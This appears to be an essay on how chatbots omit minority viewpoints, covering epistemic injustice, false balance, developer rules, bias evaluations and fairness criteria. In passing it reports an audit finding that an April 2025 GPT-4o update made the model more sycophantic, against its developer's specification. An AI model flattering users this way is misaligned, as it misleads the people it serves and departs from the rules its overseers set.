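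Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls harm by omission "generative hermeneutical erasure". He is concerned with concepts that a model has learned but uses only when asked about them. His examples come from the Akan people of Ghana, for whom *okra* is what gives life to the body and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used an Akan concept, although ChatGPT can define the words on request.

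Mollema answers the objection that cultures have so much in common that a model trained mainly on Western text will still get most things right for a Ghanaian user. The objection's example is that everyone takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that this overlap is the problem, because the model keeps the shared ideas, which are common in its training text, and loses the rarer ones that make a culture distinctive. This is a good description of how omission could affect a culture without the model producing any false sentences.

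Four questions to one chatbot cannot show how often models use Akan concepts, and Mollema does not claim that Ghanaians have begun to use these concepts less. The erasure he predicts would come later, if people rely on chatbots for explanations they once got from relatives and teachers. A study could test this prediction by following users in Ghana for several years.

### Recognition and equal standing

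Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, think that researchers have relied too heavily on accuracy. When a model misrepresents a group, the usual remedy is to collect better data about what its members believe and train the model to match. Engelmann and Susser see three difficulties with this. First, an accurate picture can help keep an injustice going, as when an image search for "doctor" returned mostly men because most doctors were men. Second, somebody has to decide whose account of a group is accurate. Third, groups have no fixed boundaries or agreed beliefs, so presenting a single portrait as accurate means taking sides in their internal arguments.

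They propose replacing accuracy with a standard from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, "parity of participation", which requires social arrangements to let all adults deal with one another as peers. Under this standard, an omission is unjust if it helps lower some people's standing. Suppose chatbots rarely explain why a Muslim family might want to keep a feeding tube in place, and hospital staff who rely on chatbots come to regard such families as irrational or in denial. The families would then no longer take part in the decision as equals. If staff already understood the families from other sources, the same chatbot answers would not be unjust to the families under this standard.

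Engelmann and Susser also distinguish two ways a model can leave out a group. It may not represent the group at all, or it may give the group the symbols of a more dominant one, so that what makes the group distinct disappears. They call the second "erasure," using the word more narrowly than most researchers do.

Fraser holds that institutions can lower people's standing by ignoring what is distinctive about them or by attributing too much difference to them. A chatbot that brought up Islam whenever a user had an Arabic name would make the second mistake while trying to avoid the first. That is a reason to explain the religious view to everyone who asks about the tube.

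Fraser's standard gives developers little to measure. Engelmann and Susser accept this, arguing that no metric can settle what equal standing requires and that people have to work it out through public argument. The standard also gives no grounds for objecting when a model omits a rare view whose holders are already treated as equals. A billionaire who wants lower tax rates for higher earners, for example, could appeal to Mill but not to Fraser.

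### Effects inside people's heads

These accounts explain why an omission might be wrong, but not how to detect its effects. Chien and Danks argue that researchers have looked for representational harm mainly in behaviour, such as discrimination or violence, and have treated that behaviour as the harm itself. They extend the definition to include changes in what people believe, feel and pay attention to, where these may lead to harm. In their example, a loan applicant whom a system labels a credit risk still gets the loan, but may think less of herself.

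One harm on their list is that people consider fewer options. A girl who sees only men on a list of soccer stars may be less likely to consider soccer as a career. The daughter who hears only about comfort and time together may never consider religious duty. Psychologists already have questionnaires that could help measure these effects, including one on decision regret that would suit families who have had to decide about a feeding tube.

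Chien and Danks did not give these questionnaires to any users, so the effects they list for the soccer conversation are possibilities. They also note that researchers would need answers from before and after a conversation, might have to follow people for years, and would struggle to trace low self-esteem or regret to one chatbot reply.

### Hummel's demand for evidence

In *Privilege Under Review* (2026), the philosopher Patrik Hummel argues that people have been too quick to see epistemic injustice in AI. His subject is AI tools in health care, such as those that score a patient's risk, but his points also apply to chatbot answers. He asks critics for evidence that an injustice has occurred and that it makes the system worse overall.

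On Fricker's account, giving someone's word little weight is unjust only if prejudice is the cause, and critics often presume prejudice without checking. The person must also know something relevant. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but a pilot doesn't wrong them by not asking them how to fly the plane. In medicine, even a real injustice may be outweighed if removing it would make patients' care worse.

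Hummel accepts that some cases meet his standard, such as NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. In a study of one part of the system, wrongly flagged patients were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Those patients and their doctors knew something that the score did not reflect, and the system led others to discount what they knew.

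The case against omission does not yet meet the same standard. Researchers have shown that models leave out many views, but they have much less evidence that prejudice is the reason. No experiment described here isolates the effect of omission on readers. Assuming the answers is risky in this field. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their results, 82 per cent expected AI advice to push people further apart, but it brought them closer together.

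Yet Hummel's own distinctions support the critic of the second invented answer. He separates deciding what a medical problem is, including which goals matter, from finding the best way to solve it. At the later stage, evidence that a tool is accurate can justify preferring it to a patient's opinion, so a chatbot may ignore a priest's theory of how feeding tubes work. But what a family owes a dying father is a question about goals. Religious families have relevant reasons for their answers to that question, and no accuracy score can show that a model's answer is better than theirs.

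Hummel also admits that a demand for evidence can be unjust if it allows only some kinds. People with fibromyalgia suffer pain that standard tests do not detect, and a doctor who trusts only the tests will conclude that nothing is wrong. Researchers studying omission could make a similar mistake if they count only positions and never check for the reasons behind them.

### Whether a model owes anyone a platform

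Another objection is that nobody is entitled to have a chatbot repeat their opinions. Newspapers reject most of the letters they receive, and the writers have no grounds for complaint. A company that builds a chatbot has no contract with Catholics or Jehovah's Witnesses, who can still publish their views elsewhere.

This is right about the people who hold a view, at least when only their wish for an audience is at stake, but it does not settle what a chatbot owes the person who asks. If a doctor tells a patient about surgery and leaves out an equally reasonable drug treatment, the patient has a complaint, even though the drug's manufacturer has none. The daughter asked how her family should decide, and an adviser who knows of a serious reason on one side should normally mention it. The duty is stronger when the adviser appears to be listing the options, as the second answer does with "Some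 families put comfort first, and others want as much time together as they can have."

An adviser's duty has limits that a right to a platform would not. It covers reasons that might help the person asking, so a model need not list every opinion or create false balance by treating a fringe claim as a serious rival. The duty is also weaker when someone asks for help with one side of an argument.

People who hold a view may still have a complaint of their own if a company treats them worse than others for no good reason. A chatbot that explained Catholic reasons for keeping the tube but never Muslim ones would be unfair to Muslims, even if the company owed neither group a mention.

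### Harm that nobody notices

The last objection is that an omission nobody notices cannot have hurt anyone. The daughter was satisfied with her answer, her family made its decision, and no one complained.

People can suffer a loss without knowing it. Someone whose job offer gets lost in the post is worse off and may never find out. The daughter is in a similar position if the religious reason would have changed her decision, or if she later falls out with her brother over a belief she could have understood. It would be odd if a harm became smaller because it also kept the victim from detecting it.

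But the comparison works only if the missing reason would have changed something. If the daughter had read the religious reason, considered it and made the same decision, it is hard to say how the omission harmed her, except perhaps on Mill's view that she would have understood her own decision better. Most omissions may be like this. The harm would then be limited to the minority of conversations in which a missing reason matters. The total number of conversations is very large, but nobody has estimated it or the share in which a missing reason matters.

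A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a model represents its users' views. People report insults because they can see them, so a company that relies on complaints will hear far more about derogation than about omission. When researchers directly asked OvertonBench participants whether answers represented their perspective, many said no.

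## Which minority views have a claim to be included

Some people who feel unrepresented by a chatbot believe things that are false, and a few want to do something cruel. A view can be rare because powerful people have ignored it or because most people have considered it and found it wrong. A developer who restored every missing view would give new publicity to both kinds. Newspapers made a similar mistake in their reporting on climate change.

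### False balance

Reporters often try to be fair by giving the two sides of a dispute about equal attention. When one side has much better evidence, the result is false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for it in a sample of 636 stories about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002.

Of the 340 stories that discussed the cause of global warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff compare this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, and conclude that such balance misled readers from 1990 onwards. Their case is strongest for the later years, because in 1990 the IPCC still thought that natural variation might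 explain much of the warming so far, and it did not report a "discernible" human influence until its next assessment.

Another 35 per cent of the stories mentioned both views but made clear that the human contribution was real. Boykoff and Boykoff consider these the closest to the science, even compared with the 6 per cent that left the sceptics out. So a writer can include the minority view without false balance by telling readers how strong the evidence is on each side.

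In 1988 and 1989 most of the newspapers' stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change, and accounts that gave both sides equal treatment became common only after a small group of sceptics had gained influence. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan in which industry opponents of climate action proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists, and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A developer who rewards a model for covering minority views without checking whether they are valid invites the same tactic, because an organised group can publish enough text to make its claim look like a neglected viewpoint.

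Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do, and found that 78 per cent gave similar attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They count this as bias too, because scientists broadly agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they confuse what the science says with what people ought to do. That seems right. Scientists can predict what will happen if emissions continue, but how much people should pay to prevent it also depends on their values. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, similarly thinks that equal weight keeps political reporting fair but causes problems in reporting on science.

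Even on political questions, giving two sides equal attention can exclude a minority view. Reporters usually pick the most widespread or most vocal positions, so a third position may get no coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff add that a new or complex idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so equal time favours the familiar one. For example, most readers understand "comfort" at once, but a chatbot may need several sentences to explain why a family might owe a dying man food and water.

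### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia's editors developed an alternative called due weight. An article must fairly represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources rather than among the public. If half the public believed something that no reliable source supported, an article could report that they believed it but not present it as a serious possibility.

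In 2003 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested a rough test for which views to include. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters who are easy to name. A view that only a tiny minority holds does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article on a side topic. The article on the Earth therefore does not discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat, but a separate article describes the people who hold it.

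This rule would have prevented much of the false balance in climate reporting. But it also leaves out whatever scholars and publishers have neglected. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an encyclopedia that followed the psychiatric literature of 1965 would have given little weight to gay people who said there was nothing wrong with them.

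A chatbot also cannot copy Wikipedia's rule exactly, because Wikipedia can give a rare view its own article, while the dying man's daughter gets only one answer. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot that explains a rare view only on request, like the hypothetical Chatbot C.

### Four tests and four views

A developer could instead judge a view by how many people hold it, by the evidence for it, by what its holders have at stake, or by whether it is consistent with other people's equal standing. The table shows the results of these tests for four views.

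| View | How many people hold it | Evidence | What its holders have at stake | Others' equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should refuse vaccines and trust in God | Few, but many in some congregations | Cannot settle the religious claim, but shows that refusal raises the risk of disease | Their faith and their children's health | Respects it, though refusal can endanger others |
| Vaccines cause autism | About a quarter of US adults | Large studies contradict it | Often a child's diagnosis | Respects it |
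| Young deaf children should not get cochlear implants | Very few, but more among Deaf people who sign | Supports some of the reasons but not others | Their language and community | Respects it |
| The state should expel an ethnic group | Varies widely by country and period | Cannot settle the question | Usually less than the people they want to expel | Denies it |

#### Religious refusal of vaccines

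Some strict Calvinists in the Netherlands refuse vaccines because they believe people should trust in God's providence. No study could refute that belief, but a chatbot can be wrong about the consequences of refusing vaccines. A measles outbreak in 2013 and 2014, mostly among unvaccinated members of these communities, led to about 2,700 reported cases and one death.

What an answer should include depends on who is asking. A parent who asks whether the measles vaccine is safe needs the medical evidence, and the answer can leave out beliefs about providence. A nurse who asks how to talk to a Calvinist family about the vaccine needs the family's reasons as the family would give them. A parent torn between the church and the doctor needs both the medical evidence and the religious reasons.

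Dhingra gives the similar example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. A model should give the same facts about drugs and dangerous doses every time, but also offer a range of treatments. An answer to the religious parent can likewise state the risks of measles firmly and still describe more than one way to weigh them against a religious duty.

#### Vaccines and autism

A popular view can have a weak claim to inclusion if the question is factual and the evidence against the view is strong. In polls by KFF, a US health research organisation, about a quarter of adults have said it is probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Judged by numbers alone, this belief has a much better claim to inclusion than the Calvinists' view. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer might include it, because the definition can admit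 a view through popularity alone. However, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk of autism among those who had the vaccine.

A good answer can reject the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and still take the parents who believe it seriously. Signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine, so a parent may have seen one follow the other. Explaining this coincidence addresses the parent's reason for the belief, which merely calling the claim false does not do.

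Developers also have to decide whose account of the evidence to trust. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. A chatbot built to follow the agency would have changed its answer that day, although no new study had overturned the earlier ones. An evidence test therefore has to be based on the studies themselves, not only on official summaries.

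#### Deaf opposition to cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. Many Deaf people (the capital letter refers to a community that shares a sign language) have opposed giving implants to young children. They argue that deafness is not a defect that needs repair, that a small child cannot consent to the surgery, and that a child who gets an implant but never learns to sign may end up without full command of any language.

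This view would be left out if inclusion depended on how many people hold it, because most people have never considered the question. Yet it may matter a great deal to parents who have to decide for a deaf child. More than 90 per cent of deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, many of whom have never known a Deaf adult. The people who hold this view have first-hand experience of the life these parents are trying to imagine for their child.

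Of the four views, this one has the clearest claim to be included in an answer. The chatbot can include it without advising against the implant. It should also tell the parents that waiting until a child can consent has a drawback, because children who get implants early generally learn spoken language better than those who get them late. The parents should also know that a child with an implant can learn to sign.

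#### Ethnic expulsion

Popularity is a dangerous test for a view like this, because a chatbot that based its list of reasonable options on governments' opinions in 1945 would have included mass expulsion. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed at Potsdam to the removal of Germans from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. About 12 million Germans fled or lost their homes in eastern Europe around the end of the war.

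The view that a group should be expelled from its own country has no claim to be included, because it denies some people an equal place there. Many arguments for expulsion also rest on false claims about the group, but correcting them wouldn't be enough to rule the view out, since someone could hold it without making any factual mistake. If a mayor asks how to reduce tension between two communities, a model should not offer expelling one of them as an option. It should still give an accurate account of people's reasons when a student asks why they supported the expulsions of 1945.

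#### Combining the tests

No single test gives sensible results for all four views. Counting adherents favours the autism claim over the Deaf view, and a test of stakes would admit the view of parents who blame a vaccine for their child's autism. A test of evidence does little to settle whether the views on providence and expulsion should be included. A test of equal standing excludes only the view on expulsion.

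The tests work better if each is used for a different decision. Evidence can determine which factual claims an answer presents as true, and equal standing can determine which values it presents as acceptable options. Among the remaining views, the stakes are a better guide to what a short answer should include than the number of people who hold each view, especially when the people deciding have little experience of the subject.

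Equal standing is the easiest of these tests to abuse, because people disagree about what it requires. Someone could argue that religious opposition to same-sex marriage denies gay people equal standing, and a believer could reply that leaving out the religious view denies believers equal standing. A narrow test would exclude only views such as support for slavery, expulsion or violence against a group, while a broad one would also exclude the sincere beliefs of many religious minorities. The narrow test seems safer for a system that serves a large part of the public, though some of the resulting harm would fall on gay readers.

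### Reporting a view without endorsing it

A chatbot can report that people hold a view without agreeing with them, but an accurate report can still mislead. A worried parent who reads only the true sentence "Some people believe that vaccines cause autism" may conclude that the question is open. Adding "Large studies have looked for a link and found none" corrects that impression without hiding the belief.

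A chatbot can go further and argue for a view when someone asks for only that side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives the example of a user asking for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved sample answer describes how he industrialised the country and also mentions that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Refusing would violate the rules. The same argument would be wrong in response to a request for a neutral history of the Soviet Union.

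A chatbot can also be unfair by attributing only one side's view. For example, it might write, "An implant will give your daughter the best start in life, although some Deaf people believe that deafness is not a defect." This presents the hearing majority's idea of a good start as a fact and the view of some Deaf people as a belief. A fairer sentence would attribute both: "Many hearing parents want their child to share their spoken language, and many Deaf adults want deaf children to share theirs."

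### Who speaks for a group

A developer who learns that answers about cochlear implants leave out Deaf people might add the sentence "Deaf people oppose cochlear implants." That sentence would be false, because many Deaf people have implants, and some of them also sign. The US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of implants for children in 1991, but by 2000 it accepted them as one choice among several. A model trained mostly on older texts could present the 1991 position as current.

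Religious groups pose the same problem. Some Catholics refuse certain vaccines because manufacturers grow the viruses in cells that descend from foetuses aborted decades ago. The Vatican has said that Catholics may use these vaccines when they have no alternative. Saying only that Catholics object to the vaccines would misrepresent the Church and most of its members, so an accurate answer needs to give the Church's teaching and also say that some Catholics disagree with it.

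Language models are poorly suited to supplying such detail from memory. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models answering as people with impaired vision sounded like outsiders. They also found that models' answers on behalf of a group varied less than those of its real members, a problem they call flattening. The two problems need different remedies. Quoting a group's members might correct a misportrayal, but quoting only one would not show how much the members differ.

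Flattening can also affect some groups more than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had the 2023 version of ChatGPT write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each. They asked for 13 kinds of text, such as biographies and horror stories, about men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

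Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about white Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Between women and men it was only 0.04. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described a hero who overcame stereotypes with compassion. Neither story is insulting, but a reader who saw only such stories would learn little about how African American men differ from one another.

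Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures of similarity and found the same pattern for race. They tested only one model, now long outdated, and compared characters and plots, not opinions. The prompts also named each character's race, which may have led the model to write stories about race. This wording makes the result more relevant here, because a developer who tells a model to "include the Black perspective" also names the group.

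A chatbot can reduce the risk by saying which members of a group hold a view and whether others disagree. "Some Deaf adults who grew up signing oppose implants for young children, while others have implants themselves" is only a few words longer than a false generalisation about all Deaf people. Developers could also ask members of the group to check such sentences. If developers rely on one organisation or a few prominent people, they may silence the group's own dissenters, which would be another epistemic injustice.

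### OpenAI's rules for its models

Developers already have rules about which views their models should present. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The version published on 27 October 2025 sets out the rules on viewpoints. That December, OpenAI announced further principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

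OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and it counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible form of steering. It says that on questions with several perspectives, models should describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. How much attention a view gets should depend on how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. This resembles due weight, except that it considers a view's popularity as well as its support in sources.

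OpenAI's example of a moral question is whether euthanasia should be legal. A model should generally describe the laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance, but it should clearly call genocide and slavery wrong. The dying father's case is close to the euthanasia example, so someone who applied these rules carefully would probably object to the second invented answer for leaving out religious duty.

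The rules protect smaller views less well. OpenAI does not define a "significant" view or specify the population in which a model should measure acceptance. Deaf people's opposition to cochlear implants has little acceptance among the public, so a model might give it half a sentence or leave it out. The ban on steering users in pursuit of an agenda may not help either, since a model can omit a view simply because its training text rarely mentioned it.

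One of OpenAI's examples treats adding a minority perspective as a mistake. A user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves a warm yes and rejects an answer that brings up the nation's unfinished work for marginalised communities and suggests using the day to amplify under-represented voices. That judgement seems fair for a user who wanted reassurance, and it shows that a minority view's claim to be included depends on the question. The example would be a poor guide to answering a user who asked what the holiday means to different Americans.

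Balance is also only a default. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models may tell it to argue against affirmative action, and its users may not know. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where it does not want outside customisation to leave out information in ways that make users less able to form informed opinions.

A model may not follow its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against such rules, notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. The audit uses one model to write prompts that test each rule and then records how another model responds.

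Asking the public about the rules can also miss some views. OpenAI had people rank four possible answers to a prompt and compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. This can show where people disagree with the company, but people can't use their rankings to support a view that all four answers leave out.

### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias. One of them, asymmetric coverage, includes omitting perspectives where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for only one side.

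The test could penalise a missing view even if the view belongs to neither party. But the grader has no list of legitimate viewpoints to check against, only instructions and some reference answers that OpenAI wrote. If the grader and the tested model have both learned little about a view, the grader may not detect that it is missing. The topics come from US party platforms and prominent cultural issues, and the prompts vary only in how liberal or conservative they are, so no question is written from the perspective of, for example, a Jehovah's Witness or a Deaf parent.

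On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models GPT-4o and o3 were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common kinds of bias. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often answers to contested questions leave something out.

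### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic has reported an assessment of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and it published its even-handedness evaluation in detail that November. In its "Paired Prompts" method, a model receives the same request from two opposing political positions, for instance to defend a Democratic health policy and then a Republican one. A grader model checks whether the tested model answers both requests equally thoroughly and willingly, whether it acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether it refuses.

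Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, but only 28 per cent of its answers acknowledged opposing perspectives. A model can help both sides equally well while rarely mentioning the other side's views to either. That may be fine when a user has asked for one side of an argument, but a high even-handedness score is no evidence that a model covers a broad range of views.

The method would detect slant between two parties, but not a view missing from both answers, because the answers would still match. For example, a chatbot's two answers would pass if they defended two parties' plans for deaf children's health care equally well but never mentioned sign language.

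The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* comes closer to testing for omission. It proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective. This lets people who hold a view judge how a chatbot treats it, but someone must first decide that their view counts as a side in the debate.

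### Government rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should be accurate about facts and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

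Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies must write the principles into their contracts, obtain documents about how the model works and how people may use it, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance requires a count of the views in an answer. An omission that comes from training text is not intentional, and users can report only the omissions they notice.

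The order could cause some omissions. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and its examples include systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". A company that wants to keep its federal contracts might give less space to views that are common among Black or transgender Americans, because it may find dropping a subject easier than defending each sentence about it. The order doesn't require this, since a model can report that people hold a view without endorsing it.

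The European Union has no rule about which viewpoints a chatbot must include. Its AI Act of 2024 deals with bias mainly in high-risk uses, which include hiring and influencing elections. These provisions don't cover an ordinary answer about a feeding tube.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to civic discourse and to fundamental rights, including media pluralism. Google's search engine is one of them, so a regulator could ask whether its AI summaries narrow the range of views that people see. But the law does not define what counts as a missing view or set a minimum number of views, and Google makes the first assessment of its own risks.

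### Whether neutrality is possible

These rules mostly aim at neutrality or objectivity. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. A moderate answer also takes a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Because a model's output is partly random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular person a biased answer.

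The argument about silence applies directly to omission. If hospitals already tend to put comfort first, an answer that leaves out religious duty supports that practice without arguing for it. But the argument does not show that every omission is unfair. It is right to leave out the view that the Earth is flat, even though doing so also favours the stronger side.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model could refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A developer could make the model treat all users alike, make it reflect each user's views, or publish an account of its biases. The last approach is to let users choose among many models with different biases.

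Presenting all reasonable viewpoints is the only approach that deals with omission in the answer itself. A model that treats all users alike may leave out the same view for everyone, and one that reflects its users' views will not tell an undecided user about a view she has never heard. Having many models helps only if they omit different views. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that presenting all reasonable viewpoints has drawbacks. Answers become long, weak views can seem as credible as strong ones, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left the word vague.

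Their test of four models shows that false balance is a practical risk. They asked 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 per cent of the questions and avoided another 17 per cent. On ordinary political questions, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints, GPT-4o provided them 99 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side 21 per cent of the time.

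Companies have since replaced all four models. The researchers chose the desired responses themselves. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators about 75 per cent of the time on a small sample. An answer that "presents several viewpoints" may present only two, so GPT-4o could score 99 per cent and still leave out minority views.

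If complete neutrality is impossible, developers have to choose which views to include, and they can at least publish their choices. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings by subject and where they come from, with separate versions for different countries. The label could also list views that tests have found missing. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then learn which views on feeding tubes it leaves out before families ask it about them.

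## Fairness criteria that address missing views

After a test shows which views a chatbot leaves out, the developer still has to decide which of them it must include. Researchers have proposed several criteria for this, some from discrimination law and others from voting theory. These criteria can lead to different decisions even in a simple case.

Suppose a town is arguing over whether its public swimming pool should set aside hours for women. The council surveys 100 residents and finds three views:

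- View A, with 60 supporters: no, because a public pool should be open to everyone at all times.
- View B, with 25 supporters: yes, for a few hours a week, because some women feel uncomfortable swimming near men.
- View C, with 15 supporters: yes, with female lifeguards and covered windows, because some women's faith does not allow them to swim where men can see them.

Residents also put the question to the council's chatbot, whose answers have room for four statements of about 25 words each. All three views would fit, and Overton pluralism would require including each of them if they are reasonable. Other criteria do not always require view C.

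### Parity between groups

Demographic parity is a standard test of automated decisions. It requires a system to give a favourable result to the same share of each group:

P(favourable result | group 1) = P(favourable result | group 2).

A bank meets demographic parity if, for example, it approves 40 per cent of loan applications from women and 40 per cent from men. Disparate impact is a legal term for a practice that harms one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Auditors often measure it by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. In 1978, US agencies adopted hiring guidelines that treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

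To apply these tests to opinions, an auditor has to decide what counts as a favourable result. One option is an answer that includes the person's own view. Suppose 20 of the 100 residents are Muslim, and ten of them hold view C, six hold B and four hold A. Of the other 80 residents, 56 hold A, 19 hold B and five hold C.

| Views in the answer | Muslims who find their view | Others who find theirs | Ratio |
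|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 0.29 |
| A and B | 50% | 94% | 0.53 |
| A and C | 70% | 76% | 0.92 |
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| None (the chatbot refuses) | 0% | 0% | – |

The test catches answers that leave out view C. An answer that gives only views A and C leaves out a quarter of the town, but it passes easily because view B is about equally common in both groups. A refusal meets demographic parity exactly. The result also depends on which groups the auditor compares, and comparing men with women could give quite a different result.

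Another option is to require the chatbot to give the same answers whoever asks. That would catch a chatbot that explains view C only to people with Muslim names, but not one that gives view A to everybody.

Other group criteria don't help here. Equalised odds, for instance, requires a system to have the same error rates for each group, so an auditor has to know the right answers. An auditor can check a bank's predictions against who eventually repaid their loans, but there is no way to learn the right answer about the pool.

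### Fairness for a model with a million uses

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that criteria like these do not carry over to general-purpose models. They point out that few people think demographic parity is enough to make even simpler systems fair.

Hiding sensitive information from the system, as when a lender deletes gender from its records, is an older approach that does not work for ordinary text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice has an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting her origin removes the explanation for the easy trip. In the pool case, deleting religion from the training text would remove the reason for view C. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from text that does not state them.

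A different problem with group criteria is that they need a defined population, a defined use and a list of the groups that matter. A court can check a tool that predicts reoffending against the people in its district, but a chatbot has no such defined population, and the relevant groups change with the task. A lender should ignore gender, for example, but a doctor often should not, so trying to remove it from a model for one purpose may damage the model for another. Two components that are each fair can also form an unfair system when combined.

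Anthis and colleagues' argument is not a mathematical proof, despite the paper's title. They acknowledge that someone may devise a framework that avoids these problems, and they leave open how close a model could come to meeting the existing criteria. Their argument works well against a company's claim that its model is fair in general, but it is much weaker against an audit of one chatbot's answers about one pool, and they also recommend evaluations for specific contexts.

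Parity can also conflict with accuracy. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which tested six language models and four image generators, formally demonstrates a trade-off between its measures of parity and accuracy. Anthis and colleagues recall a public example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been white men. Including view C in an answer to a question of values makes no factual claim about who is right, so the conflict matters less there, as long as the chatbot does not imply that the three views are equally common.

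In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) also oppose fixed rules about outputs, such as the 0.8 ratio, for models with many uses. They would instead require companies that supply models to disclose whom they supply, and organisations that build products on those models to test them in context. The council would then be responsible for checking its own chatbot. That seems sensible, but the council would still need a criterion to check against. Raman and colleagues also accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee change.

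### Matching the population

Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot would express the three views in the proportions 60, 25 and 15. This guarantees view C its share of the chatbot's statements overall, but does not guarantee that any particular answer will include it.

If each answer contained a single statement, 85 per cent of answers would omit view C. If each contained four statements, and the chatbot drew each one independently in the right proportions, 52 per cent of answers (0.85⁴) would still omit view C. View B would be missing from 32 per cent and view A from fewer than 3 per cent.

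The chatbot could instead divide the four statements in each answer among the views. In exact proportion, A would get 2.4 statements, B would get 1 and C would get 0.6, so the numbers have to be rounded. Parliaments have the same problem when they turn votes into seats. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use, gives three statements to A, one to B and none to C. The Sainte-Laguë method, used in places such as New Zealand, gives two to A and one each to B and C. Both methods count as proportional, so a developer could promise proportional answers and still leave out view C.

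Wu and Bodhwani stress that the human proportions are also uncertain, because researchers estimate them from surveys. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen residents of a large town hold view C, its true share in the town could plausibly be from about 8 to 22 per cent.

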